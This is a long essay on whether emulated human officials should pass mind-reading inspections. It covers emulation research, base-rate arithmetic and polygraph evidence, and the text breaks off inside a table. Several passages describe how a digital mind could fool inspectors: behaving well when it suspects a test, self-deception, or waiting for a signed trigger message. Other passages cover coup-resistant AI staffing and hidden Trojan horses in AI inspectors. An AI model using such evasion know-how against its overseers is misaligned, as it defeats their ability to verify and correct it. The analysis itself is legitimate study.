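# Reading the minds of emulated officials as a condition of holding power

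## What an emulated official is and what an inspection would look at

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind on a computer. Technicians would scan one person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and the connections between them, and run the model. If they captured enough detail, the model would think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human, a mouse or a fly, but the idea is definite enough that economists and philosophers have worked through what might follow from it.

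Emulations might then serve in government. An emulated official is an emulation that holds public office or comparable power over others. Her brain would be a program, so other people could record what goes on inside it while she works, far more completely than anyone can with a living minister. A readout is such a record together with an interpretation of the recorded states. Inspection means taking and judging a readout, before an appointment or during a term. The inspector, who judges the readout, could be a person, a program or another emulation. Some writers have suggested that nobody should hold power without submitting to inspection.

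### From a brain to a running model

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs, however it produces them. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. When asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up something plausible, while an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one.

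This matters for inspection because a simulated minister could give all the right speeches, while the mechanism an inspector found behind them might have nothing to do with the original woman's reasons.

To emulate a brain, researchers first record its activity while it is alive. After death, they fix it chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses (junctions) between them. Modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune them against the recordings, and connect the model to a real or virtual body. They need to know how the parts behave, but they can run the model without knowing what any given pattern of activity means.

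### How far the work has got

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach". The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue that Zanichelli and colleagues could find covered about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. As of their 2025 survey, nobody had simultaneously recorded the individual activity of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons.

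A fly's wiring carries quite a lot of its mind. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a female fly's wiring diagram into a network of 172,433 model neurons, kept the settings of an earlier published model, and put the network in a simulated body without training it. The virtual flies reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neuron connects to which, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the figure fell to 18 percent.

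The same experiments also showed gaps in the wiring diagram. An escape pathway did not reach its muscle until the researchers added an electrical coupling missing from the diagram. A smell activated 68 percent of the cells in a region where a real fly uses 5 to 10 percent, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and the company's chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and concedes that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the virtual body already had controllers for walking and grooming, so a short list of rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would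 have produced much the same video. Convincing behaviour is weak evidence of what is going on inside an emulation, including an emulated minister.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a human-scale model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. But their program draws the individual connections at random, from probabilities based on brain scans, so it doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. The synapses never change, so the model doesn't learn. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. By the definitions above, that model would be a simulation.

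Forecasts vary, and none deserves much weight. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a working digital twin of the human brain about twenty years away. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, cites an older estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg of a 50 percent chance by 2064, but is more sceptical himself. If personality or consciousness depends on brain chemistry or other fine detail, even a perfect wiring diagram could leave it out.

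### Why anyone would give an emulation power

The economist Hanson (2016) makes the fullest case that emulations would end up governing. *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations are cheap and applies standard economics to the world that results. He concludes that strong central rulers become more feasible. A ruler could run faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies of herself into the posts that need most trust. She could also reassure a wary citizen with what Hanson calls a safe. A copy of the ruler and a copy of the citizen go into a sealed computation, where the ruler's copy explains everything, and a single yes or no comes out.

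Other reasons are more hopeful. Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argues that related copies could form groups whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, and that these groups might help solve global coordination problems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions but does not develop the idea that emulations could supply a "ground truth" for human values in a world with advanced AI.

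The features that make an emulated official useful also raise three fears. The first is a seizure of power. A human usurper needs soldiers and clerks who will go along with her, but an emulated one with enough hardware could staff the ministry with copies of herself. The second is corruption. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan, and expects favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today. The third is secret loyalty, where an official appears to serve the public but in fact serves someone else, such as her clan or the company that owns her hardware. Shulman's self-sacrificing groups are an extreme version, and he warns that they could raise the risk of "overriding human values". Copying makes secret loyalty more dangerous, because a disloyal official can be copied a thousand times in an afternoon.

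### Four things to look for

In an invented case, Marta Keel is an emulated interior minister whose ministry runs the vote count at elections. Six weeks before the vote, an inspector asks whether she plans to ignore the result if her party loses. She says no, and the inspector has a readout of everything her brain did while she answered.

He might look for a lie told now. For that, he needs evidence that Keel believes her answer is false as she gives it. Signs of stress are weaker evidence, since an honest minister could also find the question alarming. Finding no lie would not show that Keel would step down if she lost. If she has never thought about losing, "no" is a sincere answer. It is also sincere if she has deceived herself into believing that she would step down, because she then holds a false but convenient belief about her own motives and is not consciously lying.

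Finding out whether an official knows about a past act takes a different method. Suppose that in March someone drafted an order for the police to impound ballot boxes in three districts. If Keel recognises the three districts' names as belonging together, and a person who had never seen the order would not, then she has some connection with it. Examiners call this a concealed information test. It works even if Keel says nothing, but the inspector must already know the details, and they must not have leaked. Recognition also doesn't prove that Keel wrote the order, because a worried aide may have shown her the draft.

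An emulation might offer a better source. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to archive copies of themselves at least once every five minutes of subjective time, and that these copies could clarify what somebody knew and intended. A copy of Keel archived in March would be unaffected by anything Keel forgot or rehearsed afterward.

The inspector, though, asked about a present intention, so he needs evidence that Keel has decided to ignore the result. An interior minister ought to think about disputed elections anyway, and she may have pictured that police order in detail to work out how to stop it. He therefore has to distinguish commitment from imagination, fear and contingency planning. He may also have to find out whether her intention depends on the margin, since she might accept a clear defeat but not one by 2,000 votes. Even a correct finding goes out of date, because Keel can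 form an intention on Thursday that she didn't have on Monday.

Keel may well not be lying, have never heard of the order, and have no plan, yet still refuse to leave once she saw the numbers. That is a disposition, a lasting tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances. She can have it without thinking about the election, so a readout of one interview may show no sign of it. The evidence has to come from many situations. Her record in office would help, as would watching what copies of her do in a staged defeat.

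The staged defeat may be a poor test, because Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation and to behave especially loyally as a result. The original Keel's thirty years of honest service may also be weaker evidence about the emulation than voters would suppose, because if Mandelbaum's worry is right, the emulation may not have her character.

### How often a test would be wrong

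Four numbers describe how well any such test performs. Suppose an inspector examines 100 officials for a present intention to ignore the election result. Ten have it (call them guilty) and ninety don't. These figures are made up, but the same arithmetic works for any figures.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

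Sensitivity is the share of guilty people whom the test flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags, here 18 of 90, or 20 percent. The base rate is the share of the whole group that is guilty, here 10 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are guilty, here 8 of 26, or about 31 percent. The test therefore catches most of the guilty, but more than two thirds of the people it flags are innocent.

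With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), which depends heavily on the base rate. The same test would have a positive predictive value of 80 percent if half the officials were guilty, but under 4 percent if one in a hundred were. In the second case, the inspector would have to get the false positive rate below about 0.8 percent for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. Officials who seriously plan to overturn an election are presumably rare in most governments, though nobody has a good count.

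A pass is also evidence of innocence. Of all the officials tested, 10 percent are guilty, but of the 74 who pass, 2 are, or just under 3 percent.

All of this depends on what "guilty" means. If a laboratory has volunteers lie about a past act and measures how often it catches them, it learns the test's sensitivity to lies about past acts. That figure doesn't show how well the test would detect Keel's intentions, and it is even less informative about her disposition.

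### Changing behaviour and changing who holds office

Inspections would matter for their deterrence effect as well as their accuracy. The deterrence effect is the change in how officials behave because they expect to be inspected. Keel, for example, might decide not to draft the police order because she has a readout due in May. She might also respond in less welcome ways, by putting off her decision until after the readout or by leaving the planning to an aide whom nobody inspects.

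The selection effect is the change in who seeks, gains and keeps office. Some schemers would never apply, and neither would some honest people who don't want a stranger going through their thoughts. Suppose half of the ninety innocent officials in the table stay away and all ten guilty ones apply. The base rate of guilt rises from 10 to 18 percent before anyone is tested. After the test, 2 of the 38 who pass are guilty, or about 5 percent. That is lower than the 10 percent expected without inspection, but about twice the share the table suggests.

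If the two guilty officials who pass got through by luck, a second inspection with the same sensitivity would probably catch them. If they got through because they conceal things well, or because they sincerely believe their own excuses, repeated inspections would keep passing them. The government would then have fewer guilty officials than before, but those left would all be hard to catch, and each could show a string of clean readouts to anyone who doubted her. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more damage a skilled concealer does than a clumsy one, and on how much everyone else relaxes once she has passed.

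If scandals fell after a government introduced inspection, it could mean that officials had started to behave better, that better people had taken office, or that the remaining offenders were hiding their abuses better. We need evidence on whether inspection, at the error rates of real tests, would reduce the abuse of power once we count its effects on both how officials behave and who takes office, or would mostly select minds that are good at concealment.

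## The arguments for and against inspecting those who hold power

Conduit, a start-up, is collecting recordings of brain activity to build what it calls telepathy. In an online argument over whether anyone should help it, one participant favoured mindreading because it could be used to screen people seeking power. Before taking a powerful post, a candidate would have to pass a test that shows whether she means well, whether she plans to do what she has promised, and whether she has hidden motives that the public ought to know about. The participant called this a weakly held opinion but thought such tests would solve one of civilisation's biggest problems.

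An inspector who gave this test to Marta Keel, the invented interior minister, would need to find out whether she now intends to accept the election result, as she promised, and whether she means well. The second is much harder to establish because it is mostly a matter of disposition. Somebody would also have to decide who gives the test, what counts as passing and who sees the results. The most detailed ideas about those decisions come from writers on emulations, most of whom weren't thinking about ministers.

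### Inspections designed for other people

Shulman is mainly interested in workers a group can trust. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the original's motives, so the group can examine some copies to learn about the rest. The methods he lists include psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software, which would be a kind of readout. Because experience might change a copy's values, each copy would work only briefly before the group deleted it and started a fresh one from the tested state.

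Shulman also imagines such copies staffing "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", so his tests would apply to officials too. But they would check for loyalty to the group that made the copies, and Shulman accepts that the group could use these officials to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to run a permanent totalitarian state. If Keel's party tested her this way, it would find out whether she would stay loyal to the party, but voters need to know whether she would give up office.

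Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the benefits of loyalty on this scale may not outweigh the drawbacks. Successful organisms and organisations enforce shared values within a single brain or firm, but much less across a species or nation. He takes this as a sign that finding and removing differences in values takes too much effort at larger scales. Human minds are already well adapted to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

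One could make a similar case about ministers. A court that can remove Keel for ignoring an election doesn't need to know what she is loyal to. But Keel runs the police, and the court needs them to carry out its orders.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes the most thorough tests of a human mind. It examines whether advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, which would require repeated checks that its staff were still loyal. Most of the staff would be AI systems, but the essay also covers testing a human through any number of digital copies. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with the copies, some relaxed and some very stressful. They could drug some copies, alter the brain chemistry of others and leave a few for years in invented surroundings. According to the essay, this should give an excellent understanding of the person's goals even without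 neural monitoring, and testers could then add software to detect signs of lying. The essay also acknowledges that some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds.

An emulation may behave well only because she suspects a test, and *AGI and Lock-in* suggests some remedies. Testers at least as capable as Keel should notice any clue she could notice, and can remove it. They could also look inside her mind for signs that she is trying to work out whether the situation is real, or change her beliefs so that she feels sure it is real. The essay treats such signs as a warning, but in a human emulation they would be weak evidence, since an honest minister who knows that people stage these tests has good reason to wonder whether she is in one.

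Testers also can't fake every situation. Suppose Keel is waiting for a message signed with a fellow plotter's secret key. Testers who don't have the key can't forge the signature, so she could behave perfectly until the real message arrives. The essay suggests supervising a mind whenever it meets something no tester could have produced. For Keel, a minister, that would mean having somebody watch her throughout her term.

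Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how to give powerful machine minds good values, and its passages on emulations discuss changing motives more than reading them. A digital counterpart of a psychoactive drug could alter what an emulation wants, so whoever controls Keel's hardware could change her motives after she passes an inspection. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests letting an earlier saved version of the mind see the effects of a change and approve or veto it.

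Bostrom and Shulman also propose an inspector, but theirs would look inside privately owned computers, where somebody could imprison, copy or mistreat digital minds without anyone outside noticing. The inspector would be a digital mind with full access. It would report whether criminal activity was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that all parties could check how it works. They put this forward "very tentatively", like the rest of their propositions. Hanson has a similar idea for police work, in which a short-lived copy of an officer studies private information and reports only violations of the law. Both designs are for inspecting citizens in general.

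Shulman also proposes a design for treaties in which two states that distrust each other would send out joint teams of copies from both sides. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and every member would have an independent way to raise the alarm. Messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so neither country could use what the team had learned to plan an attack.

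Hanson also expects emulations to be able to read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. He presents this as something any two emulations might do. An inspector could use it on Keel, but it would presumably show what she was thinking during the interview, not how she would react to losing. Hanson brings up archived copies in a discussion of law, where they are for suspects in general.

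Hanson considers rulers only in his discussion of safes, which are sealed computations that output a single yes or no. The output shows a citizen whether he would agree with the ruler if she could tell him what she knows. The ruler therefore chooses the subject and does the explaining. A safe would become an inspection only if someone else chose the question and the visitor could examine the ruler's mind as well as listen to her.

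### Keel goes into a safe

Suppose that six weeks before the vote, the electoral commission wants to know whether Keel, an emulated official, plans to ignore the result. She says she can't open her mind to anyone because it contains the names of police informants, so the commission proposes using a safe.

The commission, the government and the opposition begin by writing the question: "Does Marta Keel now intend to keep her party in office if the certified count goes against it?" Everyone has to trust the drafters, because the cabinet alone might ask whether she is loyal to the government. The drafters must also decide what the inspector should answer when he is unsure, since he can answer only yes or no. Counting doubt as a yes will flag more innocent ministers, while counting it as a no will let more guilty ones pass.

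Technicians then pause Keel and copy her. The commission has to trust that this is the copy it receives, because a friendly technician could instead supply one from last winter, before she had made any plan, or one that somebody has edited. Technicians from the opposition could watch, but they would need access to the ministry's machines, and Keel may reasonably fear that one of them will leave with a copy of her. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, since a thief could torture or enslave the copy, or extract its secrets.

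The inspector is a copy of a retired judge. He has to be honest, understand readouts and hold up under argument, because Keel's copy will be there talking to him. He shouldn't come from her clan, since Hanson thinks clan favouritism could make even professional experts unreliable. It also matters who has had access to the judge beforehand because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, people who have exact copies of a mind can experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses. Keel's staff could try ten thousand speeches on ten thousand copies of the judge and send her in with the one that worked best.

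*AGI and Lock-in* suggests having many analysts each study a small part of a mind, so that none of them takes in enough to be corrupted by it. Splitting the work would also keep each analyst from learning many of Keel's secrets. But a plan to overturn an election might look harmless in small pieces, so somebody would still have to put the pieces together.

A program with published code may have an advantage over a judge because the opposition could check the code for bias, but Keel could also practise against it. Checking is also hard. In discussing AI systems that enforce treaties, Bostrom and Shulman warn that one side might hide a "Trojan horse" too subtle for the other to find. They suggest having the less expert side build the system and the more expert side inspect it, which works only if the less expert side can build something good enough. Here the opposition would probably build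 the inspector and the ministry would check it.

Both copies now go into a sealed machine, where the judge questions Keel's copy and studies her readout. The machine's owner could secretly record the session, or ignore the judge and send out whichever answer he prefers. So neither the ministry nor the opposition will trust a machine the other owns. They might guard one jointly, much like Shulman's treaty teams.

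At noon the next day, the machine outputs yes or no. The parties fixed the hour in advance because a judge who could choose when to answer could send extra information through the delay. They also have to limit the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million (2^20), so a patient opponent could learn an informant's name through a long series of innocent-looking inspections.

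Finally, the operators delete both copies, and everyone has to trust that they have done it. Deletion protects the informants but destroys the evidence. If the answer was yes, Keel can't find out what the judge saw, even though he may have mistaken her contingency planning for a plot. If the answer was no and she then ignores the result, nobody can find out whether she fooled the judge or changed her mind a week later.

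The commission could run three safes with three judges and go with the majority. Suppose each judge has the 80 percent sensitivity and 20 percent false positive rate used earlier. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would have about 90 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false positive rate. With ten guilty officials in a hundred, 49 percent of those flagged would be guilty, up from 31 percent with one judge. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since an official's self-deception would fool all three judges. The safes wouldn't correct this, because they only limit what leaks out of an inspection and don't help a judge interpret what he sees.

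The public would have only the bit to judge by. Bostrom and Shulman note that experts might verify that an AI system is trustworthy and still struggle to convince everyone else. They think other people might have to rely on chains of trust, each believing some authority who can check. Keel's supporters would presumably choose authorities who like Keel. In the argument over Conduit, a sceptic asked how many people would change their minds about a well-known politician caught lying by a lie detector, and how many would find fault with the detector.

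### Rulers who lack consent

The main objection to mindreading in that argument was that it helps some people far more than others. Friends who work together on something they enjoy gain little from learning which of them has doubts, but a dictator gains a great deal. He can handle only so many rebels at once, and he survives partly because the people who hate him don't know how many others do. Once they find out, a revolt can spread very quickly. If he can read minds, he can pick out the doubters one by one and re-educate or kill them before they find each other.

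Lying also protects people from brutal governments. Oskar Schindler saved more than a thousand Jews during the Holocaust through constant lies and bribes. He would have had no chance against officials who could detect every lie, and neither would a border guard who pretends not to notice a forged passport.

The opponents describe a near future uncomfortably close to the proposal for testing people in power. Generals, company founders and politicians wear a headband at work and periodically have to pass a short quiz on the leader's ideas. If they show too much sympathy for a foreign country, the headband alerts the security services. If they like a rival more than the leader, they lose their jobs or worse. They have to submit to inspection to keep their power, and the leader has appointed himself inspector.

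Bostrom and Shulman also warn that better technology for coordination could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow, with less need to accommodate the wider elite. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that some coups succeed because soldiers or security forces launch them or stand aside, and that a regime could remove this risk by giving the critical jobs to AI systems that share its goals. Inspecting emulated staff could partly remove the same risk. If Keel orders the police to impound ballot boxes, the last obstacle may be a commander who would quietly lose the order, but a minister who can inspect her commanders will already have replaced him.

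One reply from defenders of mindreading was that competent dictators already stop revolts by controlling communication, so mindreading wouldn't make much difference. But such governments also put effort into informers, which suggests they still want to know who the doubters are. Another reply was that voters in a democracy could use the technology to inspect candidates and corrupt officials, and to clear wrongly imprisoned people. Perhaps they could, but that depends on who has more power when the technology arrives.

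A more useful reply was that it matters which question is asked. Asking a driver how much she has had to drink is very different from asking an official whether she is loyal to the leader, and a society could allow one question and ban the other. One participant similarly thought lie detection was probably good and general mindreading probably bad, because a detailed picture of someone's thoughts also makes her easier to manipulate. Keel's safe is an attempt to allow only the narrower kind of inspection, although the judge inside it has to read a great deal of her mind to give his one-bit answer.

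Conduit's opponents want nobody to build the technology. Emulation changes the argument in one respect, because whoever runs Keel's hardware can record her brain whether or not there is a law about inspections. The owner may not be able to interpret the recording, but is well placed to do so if anyone can. A ban on inspecting ministers might then stop the public from learning what the owner can still find out. Where officials are already emulations, that is a decent argument for letting the public's inspector in as well.

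It's harder to say where inspection should stop, since a police sergeant holds power over others, as a minister does. One opponent predicted that governments would gradually impose mindreading on the civil service, the armed forces and important research laboratories, and that the public could not realistically prevent it. A law voters passed to restrain Keel could give her an excuse to inspect everyone who might disobey her.

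### How the powerful could get round it

If the public is too weak to overthrow a dictator, it's hard to see how it could make him sit for an inspection. One opponent who raised this problem predicted that the powerful would refuse to use a public device, saying that it might leak the state or company secrets in their heads. If they used a device that they had tuned themselves, they could make it show whatever they liked.

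A safe meets the objection that some officials have real secrets to protect, but it does little to solve the problem of the private device. Two rival states can insist on joint inspection because each can refuse to sign the treaty. An ordinary citizen has no such leverage over Keel, though a court, an opposition party or a coalition partner might. Bostrom and Shulman want several stakeholders in society to supervise and control any autonomous army or security force jointly, so that nobody can use it for a coup. The same stakeholders could inspect the ministers who command it. Inspection might therefore help to preserve a balance of power in a country that already has one, but it probably couldn't create one.

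The powerful could also accept inspection and choose which loyalty to test. Another opponent expected existing institutions to write the criteria to favour obedience. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a technical reason to expect this. An institution can check either that an agent's own values match the institution's goals or that the agent is trying to do what some central authority wants. The essay guesses that an institution with very complex goals would prefer to check for obedience, partly because obedience is a more precise thing to verify. Even well-meaning designers might settle for testing whether Keel would do what the prime minister tells her, because they know how to test that and would find it harder to agree on whether she would serve the public well.

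Bostrom and Shulman's inspector and Hanson's police copies partly avoid this because they report only crimes. That would protect an official who belongs to the wrong party or privately despises the prime minister. But some governments make dissent a crime. A report that covers only crimes can also leave out what voters care about most, since Keel breaks no law by being the sort of person who would cling to office.

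Some people doubted that inspection would tell us much we don't already know. Powerful people do bad things in public and get caught lying, and often nothing happens to them. If voters ignore a minister's lies, they may well ignore her readout too. This objection seems right about open misconduct, but it is weaker if she is secretly loyal to her clan or to the company that owns her hardware, because voters can't respond to a loyalty they don't know about.

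### What a refusal would prove

Inspection might have some effect even on people whom nobody can force to undergo it. Hanson argued that a cheap, clumsy lie-detecting cap would change a lot, because anyone who refused to wear it would be admitting that she expected to lie. Honest ministers have nothing to lose by wearing the cap, so they wear it, and voters can then assume that the ministers without caps have something to hide.

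One reader promised always to refuse such a cap, with or without anything to hide, and expected at least a few others to do the same. Each person who refuses on principle weakens the inference from refusal to guilt. If we treat refusal as a test for guilt, we can measure this effect with the formula for positive predictive value. Take a hundred officials again, ten of them guilty, and suppose that eight of the guilty refuse. If no innocent official refuses, refusal proves guilt. If five innocent officials refuse, the chance that a refuser is guilty falls to 8 in 13, or 62 percent. If eighteen refuse, it falls to 8 in 26, or 31 percent. If 72 of the ninety refuse, it is 10 percent, the same as the rate among all the officials, so voters learn nothing from a refusal.

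The first few officials to refuse inspection cause most of the damage. If a handful of ministers known for honesty refused, others could refuse with much less suspicion.

Honest people would also have more ordinary reasons to refuse. The cap might pick up anxiety, surprise or inattention along with lies. The examiner could promise not to look at those, but Keel might have little reason to believe him. Even if he wore a cap while promising, he might word the promise to leave himself a loophole, or sincerely repeat something false that his employers had told him. A standard cap that outsiders could check for tampering would help. An emulated official has more to lose than a human one, because she hands over a copy of herself.

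An inaccurate test can also give innocent officials a good reason to refuse it. If the test flags 20 percent of innocent officials, Keel has a one-in-five chance of failing even if she has no plan. If she would lose the ministry by failing but only get a few bad headlines by refusing, an innocent Keel would be wise to refuse.

These reasons weaken as inspections improve. If the parties guard the safe jointly, the judge is accurate and only one bit comes out, Keel has little basis for citing secrecy or the risk of a mistake, and voters could fairly infer more from her refusal. People who object to anyone looking into a mind would still refuse, however good the safe was.

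Where inspection is a condition of office, nobody needs to infer anything from a refusal, because a candidate who refuses doesn't get the job. A candidate who agrees may not be consenting freely, though, if the alternative is to give up her career. With sitting ministers the inference still matters, and the best guide to how many honest ones would refuse is what real officials have done when asked to take a polygraph or disclose their finances. But if the whole cabinet announces that none of its members will submit to mindreading, Keel's refusal is very weak evidence about Keel in particular.

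## The field record of polygraph screening

Nobody can yet inspect an emulated minister, but governments have used polygraphs for decades to screen their own employees for disloyalty. When the National Research Council reviewed the practice for the US government in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), eleven federal agencies were screening staff this way, and most American police departments were screening recruits. Defenders and critics of the polygraph still argue about the report. The machine is crude compared with a readout, but much like Marta Keel's voters, the people running these programmes wanted to find a few dangerous people among many harmless ones, preferably before they did any damage.

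### What the machine records

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. Its practitioners believe it detects lying only indirectly, because lying about something important makes a person afraid or alert, which changes these signals. Other things also make people afraid, including the prospect of failing the test, so examiners ask several kinds of question and compare the reactions.

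Suppose Keel is still human, and an examiner wants to know whether she drafted the order for the police to impound ballot boxes. The oldest method compares her reaction to "Did you draft the order?" with her reaction to a question like "Is today Monday?" But an innocent minister would probably also react more to the first question, because her job could depend on the answer.

In a comparison-question test, the examiner also asks a question that would make almost anyone uneasy, such as whether she has ever stolen a small object from work. In theory, Keel worries more about this question than about the order if she is innocent, because she can truthfully deny the order, and less if she is guilty. Under a common scoring system, the examiner rates each comparison from +3 to −3 and uses the total to report deception, no deception or an inconclusive result. But an innocent minister could easily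 be more afraid of the question that might end her career than of the one about theft. The Council cites evidence that truthful people whom others believe guilty may react much as liars do.

The concealed information test avoids some of this by checking for recognition. The examiner might read out five lists of districts, only one of which matches the order, and then do the same for the date, the police unit and two other details. If no option stands out, someone who knew nothing would react most strongly to the right answer about one time in five, and would do so on all five questions about once in 3,125 attempts (5^5). If Keel reacts most strongly to all five right answers while denying any knowledge of the order, she almost certainly knows something about it.

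A polygraph examination also includes a long interview. Before the test, the examiner goes over the questions and often tries to convince the examinee that the machine will catch any lie. He may ask her to lie about something trivial and then show her that he can tell, sometimes by using a trick. If she reacts strongly to a question during the test, he may say that she seems to be having a problem in that area and ask why. All this can change her later reactions, so the result depends on the examiner as well as the machine.

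### Looking for an act nobody knows about

All these methods work best when the examiner knows what happened. In screening he usually doesn't, so he can't write a concealed information test. He has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorised person.

The Council gives several reasons to expect worse results from such questions. The questions sound like the comparison questions, which also ask about vague past misdeeds, so the two may provoke similar reactions. They are also ambiguous, and an honest employee may wonder whether leaving a classified computer unlocked on the way to the bathroom counts as a security violation. If somebody asked Keel whether she had ever abused her office, she might remember getting her cousin an internship, say no, and feel that she had lied. A minister who saw nothing wrong with impounding ballot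 boxes might calmly answer no to the same question.

Screening job applicants also requires assuming that deceptive answers about past conduct predict future conduct. For example, the examiner asks about past drug use, and the employer treats a deceptive answer as a sign of future spying. The Council found no plausible theory connecting the two, and no study that followed up the people hired to see whether their polygraph scores predicted security violations. An inspector trying to learn Keel's disposition from her past conduct would also need a theory and evidence linking the two.

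An examiner may correctly sense that someone is lying without knowing what the lie is about. In several simulated screenings, examiners could not reliably tell which question a deceptive person had answered falsely. Suppose Keel is guilty and reacts to a question about gifts. She admits accepting an expensive dinner, the examiner accepts that as the reason for her reaction, and no one looks into the ballot boxes.

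### How accurate it is

The Council measured accuracy with an index it calls *A*. Take one deceptive person and one truthful person at random, and *A* is the chance that the deceptive person's chart looks more deceptive. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. (Formally, it is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the examiner moves the cutoff for failing.)

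This is a better measure than the percentage of correct results, which depends heavily on who takes the test. In an agency with one spy per thousand employees, an examiner who passed everybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would never catch a spy.

For a given *A*, the error rates depend on where the cutoff is set. With an *A* of 0.8, a balanced cutoff correctly classifies 72.5 percent of liars and 72.5 percent of truthful people. A "suspicious" cutoff catches 88 percent of liars but flags half of truthful people. A "friendly" cutoff flags only 12 percent of truthful people but misses half of liars.

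The Council found 57 studies good enough to use, covering 3,681 examinations. The median *A* was 0.86 in laboratory studies, where volunteers typically committed a pretend crime, and 0.89 in seven field studies of real investigations. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison-question tests, with medians of 0.88 and 0.85, but the difference could easily be chance. At cutoffs that flagged roughly 10 percent of innocent people, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent across studies.

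The result of a polygraph test also depends partly on who reads the charts. In one experiment, six experienced interpreters judged the same thirty charts on an eight-point scale of confidence. If all six had used the same cutoff between innocent and guilty, the strictest would have judged 76 percent of the innocent people guilty, and the most cautious 27 percent.

The Council concluded that these studies probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary use. Laboratories have well-maintained machines, trained examiners and volunteers who know exactly what they are lying about. Field studies often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. This biases the results in the polygraph's favor, because an examiner may press a liar who fails the test until he confesses, while a liar who passes may never enter the study.

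The evidence on screening was thinner. One military study of a test for espionage and sabotage found an *A* of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85 percent and a false positive rate of about 22 percent. But when truthful volunteers failed, the examiners looked for another explanation for their reactions, and the researchers dropped some of these people from the results. Nobody did the same for liars who failed. In another experiment, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty. The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and found an *A* of 0.81, but the questions were about things like traffic convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which are much easier to define and check than loyalty.

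Defenders of the polygraph give higher accuracy figures. Scottish Legal News reported, in *England: Domestic abuse offenders to be forced to take lie detector tests*, that the Home Office had cited research that found single-issue tests 89 percent accurate. The article attributes the research to the American Psychological Association, but "APA" more likely stands for the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners. Other proponents claim at least 90 percent accuracy for comparison-question tests and say the Council's own analysis supports them. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) argues that these proponents misinterpreted the analysis, that the research has improved little since 2003, and that the technique's error rate is still unknown.

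By the Council's calculations, an *A* of 0.90 corresponds to 81.8 percent correct at a balanced cutoff, so an *A* of 0.89 should not be read as 89 percent correct. The defenders' figures also come from investigations of a single known issue. For field screening, Crewson (2003), in *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools*, found a sensitivity of 59 percent, compared with 79 percent for medical screening tests. The American Polygraph Association published that review in its own journal, so hostility to the polygraph is unlikely to explain the low figure.

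### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The Council calculated how a test with an *A* of 0.90, which it considered better than real screening could achieve, would perform on two imaginary groups of 10,000 people. The first group is made up of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. The second is made up of national laboratory employees, ten of whom are spies. Both groups take the same test, at three cutoffs.

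| Group | Sensitivity | Guilty flagged | Innocent flagged | Total flagged | Guilty passed | Innocent passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 4,800 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
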